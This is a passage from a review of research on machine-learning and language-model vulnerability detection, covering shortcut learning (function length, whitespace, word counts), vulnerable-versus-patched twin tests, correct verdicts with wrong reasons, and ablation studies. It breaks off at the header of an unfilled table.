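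In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) trained six transformers on the Devign data and applied eleven changes to the test functions, none of which affects whether a function is vulnerable. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost.

| Change to the test functions | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Inserting whitespace | under 1 on average |
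| Renaming the function or its parameters, or deleting comments | about 1 or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| Inserting code from the training set as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |
| Defining an extra function and calling it | 1.8 to 18.1 |

Across all changes and models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points. The models' average accuracy was 65.7%, and a program that always answered "safe" would get about 54%, so the changes removed more than a fifth of the models' lead over that program.

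Accuracy also understates the effect, because a wrong verdict that becomes right cancels out a right one that becomes wrong. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) counts changed verdicts directly. The study applied 16 meaning-preserving changes to the 2,732 functions in the Devign test set and found that VulBERTa and PLBART, two of the models Risse and Böhme had tested, changed their verdict in 49% of cases.

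That is about as often as two coin tosses disagree, and it's hard to reconcile with Risse and Böhme's finding that these two models, whose accuracy was around 64%, lost only about 2 points on average. If half the verdicts changed and accuracy fell by only 2 points, about two thirds of the wrong verdicts would have had to become right. The two studies changed the code in different ways, which may explain some of the gap, but the 49% figure needs confirmation.

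Risse and Böhme also retrained the models on altered code. When the training and test functions were altered in the same way, the models recovered 69% of the lost accuracy. When they were altered in different ways, the loss was about 30% larger than without retraining. The models had apparently learned to ignore one particular alteration rather than irrelevant code in general.

If reordering the parameters changes a verdict, that verdict depended at least partly on something other than the bug, though it may have depended on the bug too. Stable verdicts do little to show that a model relies on the bug. Model A, which reacts to `printf`, would pass every test in the table as long as the inserted code and comments did not contain that word.

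### Removing the bug and leaving the rest

Comparing a vulnerable function with its fixed twin is a more direct test. Because the two versions are nearly identical, a classifier that reacts to anything other than the bug will usually give both the same verdict, as Models A and B would with the ten-slot function. In their paired test on PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues sort pairs into four groups: both verdicts right, both wrong, both functions flagged, and both called safe.

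Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, a set of 26,200 functions, by pairing every vulnerable function in the Devign data with its patched twin. Half the functions are vulnerable, so a classifier that always gives both twins the same verdict has an accuracy of 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Trained and tested on Devign | Trained on Devign, tested on twins | Trained and tested on twins |
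|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3 | 41.4 | 61.6 |
| CoTexT | 67.3 | 50.3 | 60.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5 | 34.2 | 59.6 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1 | 29.4 | 57.1 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9 | 52.7 | 60.2 |
| PLBART | 63.3 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Average | 65.7 | 43.4 | 59.8 |

None of the six models trained in the usual way did meaningfully better than guessing. Three did much worse, which is strange. CodeBERT's accuracy of 29% means that it flagged only the patched version in at least 41% of the pairs. Reversing all its verdicts would distinguish vulnerable from patched versions with 71% accuracy, yet CodeBERT trained on such pairs managed only 57%. The recall and false-alarm rate that Risse and Böhme report for the same test imply an accuracy of 37% rather than 29%, perhaps because the figures come from different stages of training. The very low accuracies are therefore less reliable than the finding that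 no model did meaningfully better than 50%.

Wrong labels also limit the accuracy any classifier could reach on this test. If a "vulnerable" function never had a vulnerability, its patch removed nothing, so a perfect classifier would give both versions the same verdict and be marked wrong on one. If a share $q$ of the vulnerabilities are genuine, the best possible accuracy is $(1+q)/2$. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the vulnerable functions and judged 68 to be genuine, which would put the maximum at 84%. Ding and colleagues found only 24% of Devign's labels correct, which would put it at 62%. By the stricter estimate, the 60% that the models reached after training on the twins is close to the highest accuracy possible from the code alone.

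### Longer functions get higher scores

PrimeVul has more reliable labels, and the results on its twins are similar. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of "vulnerable" that a classifier assigns to each twin, since two nearly identical functions often fall on the same side of the alarm threshold. Its *PairRank* score is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version gets the higher probability, with ties counting half. A classifier that ignored the fix would score 50%. On 564 test pairs, CodeBERT scored 41.9%, CodeT5 42.3%, UniXcoder 42.7% and GraphCodeBERT 45.6%. All four gave the fixed version the higher probability more often than not.

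Bian and colleagues attribute this to function length. A fix usually adds a check, and the fixed version was longer in 475 of the 564 pairs. Where it was more than 15% longer, CodeBERT's PairRank was only 26%. Classifiers can learn from PrimeVul that longer functions are more likely to be vulnerable, because 9.4% of the longest fifth of functions in its training set are vulnerable, compared with 0.27% of the shortest fifth. Ranking the test functions by length alone gives a ROC-AUC of 81%, almost as good as CodeBERT's 84%.

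In one pair, from the operating system SerenityOS, the vulnerable function parses ZIP files without fully checking their lengths, and the fix adds the missing checks. CodeBERT flagged only the fixed version as vulnerable. When the researchers left the bug in place and instead inserted wordless comments with as many tokens as the added checks, CodeBERT flagged that version too.

They repeated this with 133 pairs in which the fixed version was longer and everything fitted within the input limit. They padded the vulnerable version with real comments from unrelated safe functions, first until it was as long as the fixed version, then until it was longer by the original difference in length. The table gives PairRank in percent.

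| Model | Original pair | Padded to equal length | Padded until longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12 | 83 | 91 |
| UniXcoder | 28 | 49 | 59 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22 | 56 | 70 |
| CodeT5 | 19 | 77 | 89 |

Adding the same padding to both versions preserved the difference in length and left all four models below 50%. The ranking reversed when the researchers changed one irrelevant property and left the bug in place, which is about the most direct evidence the field has of models relying on a shortcut.

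CodeBERT's high score in the equal-length column may not mean that it recognises most fixes once length no longer interferes, because the score depends on the padding. Its PairRank at equal length was 83% with real comments, 71% with unused variables, 51% with comments written by a language model, and 28% with comments made only of hyphens. All four kinds of padding bring the functions to the same length, so the text of the padding must matter too. The 83% may partly reflect comments that happened to make the vulnerable version look worse.

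Big-Vul was an exception, with a PairRank of 60% for CodeBERT. Bian and colleagues suspected this was because the training set they had built from it included the fixed versions of 98% of the vulnerable functions as safe examples, and because the likelihood of vulnerability rose less steeply with function length than in PrimeVul. When they retrained the model without the fixed versions, PairRank fell to 48%. Making the rise with length steeper instead lowered it to 53%, and doing both lowered it to 45%. F1 stayed between 56% and 57% throughout, so it did not reflect the classifier's shift towards ranking the fixed versions as more likely to be vulnerable.

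Length is only one of many simple properties that correlate with the labels. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, computed 23 metrics for each PrimeVul function, such as the number of loops, `goto` statements, local variables and pointer operations. A classifier that received only these metrics got an F1 of 20.3%. UniXcoder, the best of the language models, got 20.7%, a lead well within the variation between runs. LineVul got 18.5%, and random guessing 4.4%. A single metric was enough to reach more than 90% of the language models' performance.

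Two classifiers can reach the same F1 in different ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that UniXcoder counts loops. Weissberg and colleagues therefore tested two further predictions. If the language models used information that the metrics lack, combining the two should improve detection, but it didn't. If the models depended on the properties the metrics measure, changing a metric should change their predictions, and the predictions did tend to shift in proportion to the change. An edit that alters one metric usually alters other things as well, so this test doesn't isolate each property as cleanly as padding isolates length. But the result is still consistent with the models getting much of their remaining skill on a cleaned dataset from recognising large and complicated functions.

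Longer functions may be more likely to contain vulnerabilities. If so, size can help reviewers decide what to review first, but it doesn't show whether a particular function has a bug, and it gives the wrong answer whenever a repair makes the code longer.

### Scores from word counts, and bugs that one function can't show

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) tested an even cruder baseline in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. They trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, only on how often each word occurs in a function. The classifier had no information about word order, so its verdict couldn't depend on whether a check comes before or after the access it is supposed to protect. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

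| Dataset | Measure | Word counts | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | F1 | 86% | 96% |
| Devign | F1 | 62% | 68% |
| Devign | Accuracy | 63% | 68% |
| DiverseVul | F1 | 11% | 48% |

On Big-Vul, a classifier can evidently get a very high score without following the logic of the code. The F1 on Devign is much weaker evidence of this. Nearly half of Devign's functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of about 65%, more than the word counts achieved. Accuracy is a better measure there, because always answering "safe" would get only 52%. Word counts beat that baseline by about 11 points, and the best classifier beats it by 16.

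The pattern doesn't hold on DiverseVul, a newer collection that also went into PrimeVul. A classifier using only word counts performs very poorly there, while the transformer CodeT5 scores 48%. CodeT5 must therefore be using something beyond word frequencies, although this could be another shortcut. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that word frequencies are enough for high scores on two popular datasets, not that the published classifiers rely on them.

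They also argue that the task itself is often impossible. Two security researchers read 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of the three datasets and judged 151 of the 300 to be genuinely vulnerable. (They accepted 39% of the labels in Big-Vul and 47% in Devign, so they were more lenient than Ding and colleagues.) They judged that none of the 151 vulnerabilities could be recognised from the function alone.

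One example is a function in TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for running neural networks on small devices. It divides by its parameter `num_splits` and crashes if that is zero. Whether `num_splits` can ever be zero depends on the calling code, which a function-level classifier never receives. Most of the other cases also depended on a function argument or on the behaviour of another function. The researchers then took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable, and they succeeded with 82.

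If the label depends on code outside the function, a classifier can't reach near-perfect scores by reasoning about the function alone, so an F1 of 96% on Big-Vul is itself a warning sign. Risse and colleagues go further and call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the good scores, but relevant evidence inside the function could also raise a score above chance. For example, a function that divides by an unchecked parameter is not certain to be vulnerable, but it is probably riskier than one that checks, and a classifier that detects the missing check would be using relevant evidence.

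Missing context doesn't easily explain the low PairRank on PrimeVul. In the twin test, the code outside the function is usually the same before and after the fix, so a classifier can give the version with the extra check a lower probability of being vulnerable without seeing that code.

### Whether whitespace explains LineVul's score on Big-Vul

LineVul has an F1 of 91% on Big-Vul in its own paper and in the tests by Pintore and colleagues. Steenhoek and colleagues trained it on the same training and test split and got 39%. They report changing the setup in two ways, by limiting every model to 512 tokens and by rewriting every function with exactly one space between tokens. The rewriting removes indentation, line breaks and trailing spaces without changing what the program does, except in rare cases such as preprocessor macros.

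The limit is unlikely to explain the difference, because LineVul had a 512-token limit from the start and removing whitespace, if anything, leaves room for more code. Whitespace is therefore the most likely cause. As further evidence, Bian and colleagues report in an appendix that 59% of the Big-Vul functions that a fix had changed contained trailing spaces, compared with 2.3% of the unchanged ones.

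If the same shares hold for the functions labelled vulnerable and safe, a program could ignore the code and flag every function with a trailing space. With 5.8% of the functions vulnerable, its precision would be about 61% and its recall 59%. Its F1 would be about 60%, well above LineVul's 39% on the normalised code. A classifier that combined this clue with others could plausibly do much better.

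Two further results fit the suspicion. In Pintore and colleagues' tests on Big-Vul, CodeBERT's F1 was 51 points below LineVul's. Steenhoek and colleagues gave both models the same normalised text and got 41% and 39%, so the gap disappeared. In Bian and colleagues' study, CodeBERT had an F1 of 57% on Big-Vul functions without trailing spaces. But they also kept all functions from one commit together when dividing the data, and added the fixed versions of vulnerable functions as safe examples. Both changes would make the task harder even if the spaces had remained.

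The word-count result is hard to reconcile with the whitespace result. If the word counts exclude whitespace, a classifier can reach an F1 of 86% on Big-Vul without any formatting clue, so normalising the whitespace shouldn't have brought a much more powerful classifier down to 39%. Some other difference in training or preprocessing would then have to explain much of the drop. If the words were split with spaces or line breaks still attached, the counts could contain the same clue, and the two results would no longer conflict.

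Risse and Böhme's finding that extra whitespace changed accuracy by less than one point is also inconclusive. Their models were trained on Devign, and a classifier should learn to use trailing spaces only if they correlate with the label in its own training data.

Leakage through whitespace remains a well-supported hypothesis, because none of these studies retrained LineVul on Big-Vul with whitespace as the only difference. A small experiment could test it by using the original training program and data split to train LineVul twice, once on the functions as published and once with their whitespace normalised. If F1 fell from about 91% to about 40%, whitespace would be the cause. If it stayed near 91%, the explanation would have to be something else in the setup that Steenhoek and colleagues used.

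## Large language models: written reasons and internal components

The classifiers discussed so far return only a label, so researchers had to infer the basis for it from scores or edits. A large language model can also give a written reason for its label, which someone who knows the bug can compare with the real cause. The reason can be a missing check, such as the one in libxml2, where the vulnerable code has no faulty line to highlight.

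### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Lu, Zhao and colleagues made this comparison for ten language models in *Beyond True or False* (2026). Their test set contains 114 publicly known vulnerabilities, with vulnerable and patched versions of the code for each. The models also received surrounding code, such as the functions that call the one in question, so missing context is less likely to explain their errors than in function-only tests.

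GPT-5 wrote an account of each vulnerability's real cause, using the public description, the fix, the developers' discussion and related bug reports. For 100 of the 114 vulnerabilities, two of the researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's account, and their conclusions matched it every time. The evidence on the other 14 was conflicting or thin at first, so the researchers settled those by hand.

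Each model answered two prompts. The basic prompt asked whether the code contained a vulnerability. The guided prompt asked whether it contained a specific type of weakness from CWE, a public catalogue. GPT-5 then compared the stated cause with the real one in all 4,560 answers. It accepted differences in wording but rejected answers that identified the wrong variable or function as the cause, left out an essential step, or gave only a generic explanation.

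| | Basic prompt | Guided prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,280 | 2,280 | 4,560 |
| Correct verdicts | 1,172 | 1,222 | 2,394 |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason | 406 (34.6%) | 319 (26.1%) | 725 (30.3%) |

The researchers checked the judge by reading 400 answers, half of which it had accepted. It was wrong on 1.5% of the accepted answers and 9% of the rejected ones, for an average accuracy of 94.75%. If the same error rates hold among correct verdicts, about 29% of those verdicts have a wrong reason, so the judge's mistakes barely change the estimate. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes another check, inserting known errors into valid reasoning and counting how many the judge catches.

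A bigger problem is that the models were barely better than guessing. Half the functions were vulnerable, and only 52.5% of the verdicts were right. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of about 60% to 65%, while flagging every function would give 67%. Many of the correct verdicts could be luck, which would help explain why many come with wrong reasons. The 30.3% figure therefore may not hold for a more accurate detector, and all ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

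The figure also combines correct "vulnerable" verdicts with correct "safe" ones. Each prompt produced only 1,140 answers about vulnerable functions, so some of the 1,172 correct verdicts under the basic prompt must be "safe" verdicts. Safe functions have no bug to name, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how the judge scored the reasons given for calling them safe. If the judge accepted most of these reasons, it rejected the reasons for well over 30% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts.

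Under the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but named the right cause in fewer than 10%, so it gave a wrong reason for at least seven in eight of its correct detections. It produced about a fifth of the 406 wrong reasons under that prompt. Grok-4, one of the strongest models, gave a wrong reason for 39 of its 128 correct verdicts (30.5%), counting both "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" verdicts.

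A stricter test requires a model to reason correctly about both a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 did so on fewer than 30% of the pairs. The failures include pairs in which the model never found the vulnerability, so the result doesn't establish Lu and colleagues' claim that a model that has identified a vulnerability fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time.

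### How the reasons go wrong

One of the published examples is a function called `get_conn_text`, which in outline does this:

```c
char addr_text[MAXPATHLEN];
/* for a local (AF_UNIX) connection: */
strncpy(addr_text, ...);
/* later: */
sprintf(addr, ...);
```

The bug is in the call to `strncpy`, which reads past the end of the data it copies from. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not one of the ten models, correctly called the function vulnerable. But it blamed `sprintf` for writing without a size check, and described the use of `strncpy` as a partial safeguard and "good practice". A developer who followed the model's explanation would change the `sprintf` call and leave the bug in place.

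That explanation fits a common rule of thumb, since `sprintf` has no size limit and `strncpy` does. Like Model B's behaviour, it depends on which functions appear and not on what happens to the data.

From the 400 answers they read, the researchers derived twelve types of failure in four groups:

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Focus | Examining code unrelated to the vulnerability |
| Understanding the code | Misreading the flow of data, the flow of control, the logic inside a function, or the interaction between functions |
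| Logic | Ignoring counter-evidence, taking a superficial feature for the cause, assuming something false about the environment, contradicting an earlier statement |
| Generated text | Inventing code that isn't there, constructing a far-fetched attack, repeating generic remarks |

GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 answers with a wrong reason, including those with a wrong verdict. Misunderstood code and faulty logic were the most common errors for every model. In 109 of its 456 answers, for example, DeepSeek-V3 ignored counter-evidence such as an existing check, while Grok-4 invented code in only 21. The typical wrong reason is therefore about code that is in the function, which makes the error harder to spot.

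Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated reasons stay correct after changes irrelevant to the bug. They took 100 programs from the Juliet suite and removed the comments and names that give away the answer. They then made changes that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming variables and adding unused code, without touching the lines that cause the bug. The table gives *reasoning F1* (in percent), which counts a vulnerable function as detected only if the stated cause is right.

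| Model | Basic, original | Basic, altered | Guided, original | Guided, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 19 | 44 | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 9 | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 12 | 67 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 12 | 69 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 24 | 51 | 58 |
| QwQ-32B | 89 | 72 | 89 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 58 | 87 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 23 | 96 | 80 |
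| Grok-4 | 69 | 24 | 93 | 73 |
| Average | 53 | 27 | 62 | 48 |

Under the basic prompt, the average fell by half. The researchers conclude that even correct reasons often depend on how the code looks. However, they don't make clear whether the original versions in this comparison still contained the giveaway comments and names. If they did, part of the fall comes from removing them. The two sets also don't match exactly. The recall figures are consistent with 50 vulnerable programs in the original set and 52 in the altered one, but two extra programs can't explain a fall of this size.

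### Lucky hits

In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) call a correct "vulnerable" verdict with a wrong reason a *lucky hit*. Their *lucky hit rate* is the share of lucky hits among the vulnerable functions a model flagged, so it excludes "safe" verdicts.

DREA uses two models. A *planner* identifies a possible flaw in a function and requests code from elsewhere in the project, which an *explorer* retrieves. In one example, a Python method called `publish` checks whether a user may publish drafts in general, but not whether the user may publish this particular draft. The check looks adequate when the method is read alone. Seeing the flaw requires reading neighbouring methods, which pass the draft to the permission check, and the default policy, which lets anyone publish.

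The test set has 100 vulnerable Python functions and their fixed versions. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reason matched the documented vulnerability. On 50 sampled cases, it agreed with one security researcher 96% of the time and with another 94% of the time. The table compares DREA with the same planner model reading the function alone.

| Model | Setup | Vulnerable functions flagged | Right reason | Lucky hits | Lucky hit rate | Fixed twins flagged |
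|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DREA | 80 | 36 | 44 | 55% | 45 |
| | Function only | 39 | 23 | 16 | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-4.7 | DREA | 59 | 32 | 27 | 46% | 38 |
| | Function only | 54 | 29 | 25 | 46% | 43 |
| GPT-5.2 | DREA | 53 | 36 | 17 | 32% | 28 |
| | Function only | 42 | 31 | 11 | 26% | 25 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 found more than twice as many vulnerable functions with DREA as without it, but in 28 of the 41 additional detections it did not name the right cause. Its recall was 80%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2, although each model named the right cause in 36 functions.

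Many lucky hits may be ordinary false alarms that happened to fall on a vulnerable function. A model that flags a function for something unrelated to the bug will usually flag the fixed twin too, and every row has at least as many flagged twins (last column) as lucky hits. Confirming this would require comparing the reasons given for the two versions, but Sun and Meng judged reasons only for the vulnerable ones.

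Some lucky hits may be real discoveries, because a function can have two bugs and the judge rejected any reason that described a vulnerability other than the documented one, however plausible. Still, many of the rejected reasons seem more like guesses. Models often gave "insufficient input validation" as the reason whatever the actual type of vulnerability, and that description would also fit many safe functions.

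Access to more context can improve the reasons a model gives. In a small additional experiment by Lu and colleagues, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which could search the whole project, reached a reasoning F1 of 78% and 81%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without such tools scored between 70% and 75% on the same functions with the same prompt, depending on the format required for its reasoning.

*QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on 15 vulnerabilities and their patched versions. Even when the prompt included similar vulnerabilities and their fixes, the best model, GPT-4, gave a correct verdict with a correct reason in only 33% of its answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 19% and gave a correct verdict with an incorrect reason in another 31%, so about three in five of its correct verdicts came with an incorrect reason.

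These numbers come from a weaker method than having a judge check whether each reason identifies the cause. A program turned each reason into a vector and measured how close it was to the vector of the reference explanation. A score of 0.55 was apparently the threshold for a correct reason. This measures whether the two texts share a topic more than whether they agree. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4 wrongly called the code safe and scored 0.37, while Llama 3 called it vulnerable for the wrong reason and scored 0.35. The report that blamed `sprintf` and praised `strncpy` might well score high, since it mentions the right functions.

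### A correct reason may not be the one the model used

A wrong reason from a language model is a clear warning about its verdict, but a correct one is weaker evidence in the verdict's favour, because the model can produce the reason and the verdict separately.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on those before it. One of the answer formats used by Safdar and colleagues puts the prediction before the reason, so the written reason can't have influenced the verdict. Suppose a language model behaved like Model A and answered "yes" to the ten-slot function because of `printf`. If then asked to explain, it would give the most plausible fault in the code as its reason, and might correctly point to `buf[11]`. A judge would accept the reason, although the model would have given the same verdict without the overflow. Safdar and colleagues acknowledge that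 explanations can be after-the-fact rationalisations.

A reason written before the verdict can influence it, but may not. After processing the code, the model may already be more likely to answer "vulnerable" and then write an argument that supports that answer. With public vulnerabilities, it may also name the right cause by repeating the official description from its training data rather than by analysing the code.

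Changing the input gives better evidence than the written reason alone. If the model names `buf[11]` as the fault, a tester can change the index to 9 and check whether the model withdraws its verdict or keeps it and cites a different fault. The tester can also change a key statement in the model's written reason, such as the size of the buffer, and have the model continue from there. If the verdict stays the same whatever the edited reason says, it probably did not depend on that reason.

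Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write its reasoning as a chain of steps that cite earlier steps, and rewarded it for complete chains and for conclusions that matched the real cause. Under the basic prompt, this training raised reasoning F1 on 57 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions to 71%, from 54% with a plain question and 66% with step-by-step reasoning. The trained model named the right cause in 33 of the 57 vulnerable functions. The training makes the model's reports more useful, but it doesn't ensure that the verdict is based on the written reasons, because the reward depends only on what the model writes.

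### Switching off parts of Gemma

Researchers can intervene inside the network instead of relying on the model's written reason. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) did this in *Dissecting the Black Box* with Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model with 26 layers of eight attention heads each. They had it classify 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul without training it for the task.

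They first looked for heads whose attention differs between correctly flagged vulnerable functions ($V$) and correctly cleared safe ones ($S$), using the score

$$I = (\bar m_V - \bar m_S) + 0.5\,(\bar H_S - \bar H_V)$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and $\bar H$ is its average entropy, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The five top-ranked heads scored from −0.41 to −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors" and propose that the model recognises safe patterns, such as bounds checks, and answers "vulnerable" when it finds none.

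Function length could produce the same scores. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens has a largest weight of $1/n$ and an entropy of $\ln n$. If the safe functions had 100 tokens and the vulnerable ones 300, such a head would get

$$I = \left(\tfrac{1}{300} - \tfrac{1}{100}\right) + 0.5\,(\ln 100 - \ln 300) \approx -0.56$$

This head does not detect anything, but it would outrank all five "safety detectors". Bian and colleagues found that vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer than safe ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues used equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions but report no control for length.

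Length may also explain their finding that vulnerable code activates far more of the network. They counted 25,000 to 220,000 active values per layer for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. A single token's vector in this model has 2,304 values, so the counts must be totals across many tokens, and a longer function would have a higher count whether or not it contained a bug.

The interventions are stronger evidence because they test what the verdict depends on. The researchers replaced a whole layer's activity with its average over the dataset, or switched off individual attention heads and neurons, and ran the model again.

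| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still called safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Attention head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Gemma scores 100% in the first row because the researchers used only functions that it had already classified correctly. Any change could therefore only lower the score. The percentages fit a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions the model got right, it had flagged only 35% of the vulnerable functions before this selection.

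Removing layer 11 clearly disrupts Gemma's verdicts. Without it, the model flagged safe functions more often (35%) than vulnerable ones (6%). A model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would flag both equally often, so the verdicts still depended on some difference between them.

Switching off head 2 in layer 0, one of the five "safety detectors", changed 38% of the flagged functions to "safe" and only 5% of the safe ones to "vulnerable". This contradicts the proposed mechanism. If the model answers "vulnerable" when these heads detect no safety pattern, switching one off should produce more "vulnerable" verdicts. The paper is also inconsistent about the model's default. In one passage the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it recognises no safety pattern, and in another its default state is "neutral or safe". The ablations mostly fit the second description.

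The table also doesn't show the effect of removing parts that should not matter. The researchers removed only layers they already suspected, so we can't tell whether removing other parts, such as layer 15 or a random set of 20 neurons, would have done similar damage.

### What it takes to give a component a role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined how much such experiments can establish about an attention head. The study concerns arithmetic, comparisons, dates and times, not code, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It separates four kinds of evidence:

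- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a simple program can read information about the task from the head's activity.
- **Reversal:** putting the head's original activity back repairs the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the activity into a different prompt carries the supposed function with it.

In one case, Qwen2.5 answered questions that added or subtracted clock times. Removing a set of five attention heads damaged its answers, and restoring the leading head's activity at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing that head. To test whether this head held the instruction to add, Quirke copied its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head had therefore carried over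 general context from the other prompt, not the instruction to add.

None of the heads in the full transfer test passed it cleanly. The test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke warns that a head that fails to transfer may still carry something reusable. But these results show that the first three kinds of evidence can all be present without the fourth.

The evidence on Gemma is mostly of the first kind. Al Atiiq and colleagues also inserted the average activity of safe functions into vulnerable ones, which at layer 14 changed more than 45% of the verdicts to "safe". That average would include anything typical of the safe functions, such as their length, and the study reports no matched control. A better test would copy the activity from the patched version of a function into the vulnerable version. If the model bases its verdicts on the faulty code, they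 should then change to "safe" much more often than when the activity comes from another vulnerable function of the same length.

### Inputs that trigger the bug, and patches that stop it

Judges and reference explanations work only for bugs that someone has already described. Safdar and colleagues cite work in which language models helped find 14 previously unknown vulnerabilities in bug bounty programmes, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. A new finding has no published cause to compare with the model's reason, but the finder can run the program to check that reason. Lu and colleagues describe this as the last stage of handling a vulnerability, when someone confirms the diagnosis with a working exploit or a patch.

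Suppose a model reports that this function doesn't check its index:

```c
void f(int i) {
  char buf[10];
  buf[i] = 0; }
```

If the claim is correct, the call `f(11)` will write outside the array. Such a write doesn't always crash a program, so testers often compile the code with a checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it detects an invalid memory access and reports the line. If that line is the write to `buf`, the bug is real and the model located it correctly. A crash elsewhere would be a different bug and wouldn't confirm the claim.

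A patch can also test the diagnosis. After someone adds the missing check, `f(11)` should no longer cause an error, and `f(5)` should work as before. Testing `f(5)` matters because deleting the write would also stop the error. In the `get_conn_text` example, a patch based on the model's report would change `sprintf`, but an input that triggers the faulty read in `strncpy` would still trigger it, showing that the diagnosis was wrong.

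Vulnerabilities that don't cause a crash need their own tests. For the `publish` method, the test could log in as one user and try to publish another user's draft. The attempt should succeed on the vulnerable version and fail on the fixed one.

The demonstration should go through the real program where possible. A tester could crash the TensorFlow Lite function by calling it directly with `num_splits` set to zero, but that doesn't show the program is vulnerable if no caller can pass a zero. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the code is safe, since the right input may be hard to find.

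Running the code can confirm a reported bug regardless of what the model based its verdict on. A system that flagged every function and passed them all to a fuzzer would also eventually produce real crashes, but the fuzzer would have found them without the model's help. To measure the model's contribution, researchers need to run the same fuzzer for the same amount of time on randomly chosen code and count how many more bugs it finds with the model's help. The random lines in Ganz and colleagues' crash test served a similar purpose.

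## Whether steering a model towards the faulty statements improves it

If a classifier does poorly because it ignores the bug, directing it to the faulty statements should help. Some researchers have checked whether higher alignment (more overlap between highlighted and faulty code) goes with a higher F1 in existing models. Others have changed the model's input or training and measured the effect.

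### Two correlations that point in opposite directions

Steenhoek and colleagues (2023) found that alignment with potentially vulnerable statements was higher where F1 was higher. Pintore and colleagues found the reverse, a rank correlation of about −0.61 between F1 and Detection Alignment, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

The positive result comes mainly from comparing datasets. The four models aligned better on D2A and Devign than on Big-Vul, and had a higher F1 on those two datasets. The table compares their F1 with the F1 a program would get by flagging every function, which depends only on the share of functions that are vulnerable.

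| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | F1, flagging everything | F1, the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 53% | 70% | 57–68% |
| Devign | 46% | 63% | 54–59% |
| ReVeal | 10% | 18% | 41–43% |
| Big-Vul | 6% | 11% | 39–41% |

On D2A and Devign, no model beat the program that flags everything, but on Big-Vul all four beat it easily. The models therefore aligned best on the datasets where their F1 is least impressive. The overlap expected by chance probably also varies with each dataset's share of PVS tokens. The correlation may come entirely from differences between the datasets.

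Pintore and colleagues avoided this problem by testing all their models on the same Big-Vul functions, with the lines marked by the fix as the faulty code. But they had only eight usable models, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The sign also depends on the attribution method. Ranking the eight models by their published scores gives −0.31 with first-layer attention, +0.45 with last-layer attention, −0.55 with AttnLRP and −0.45 with integrated gradients. None of these matches the reported −0.61. The negative values are due in large part to the three models trained on Devign, which had very low F1 but high alignment.

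Neither correlation can show what would happen to F1 if someone raised a model's alignment.

### Marking the risky statements in the input

Steenhoek and colleagues tried two ways of pointing out the PVSs to a model. *Mark* puts a special "begin" token before every token of a PVS and an "end" token after it. *Prepend* puts a copy of the PVSs, up to 100 tokens, and a separator before the unchanged function. They then fine-tuned the same four models on the annotated functions. The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points, with Mark first and Prepend second.

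| Model | D2A | Devign | ReVeal | Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
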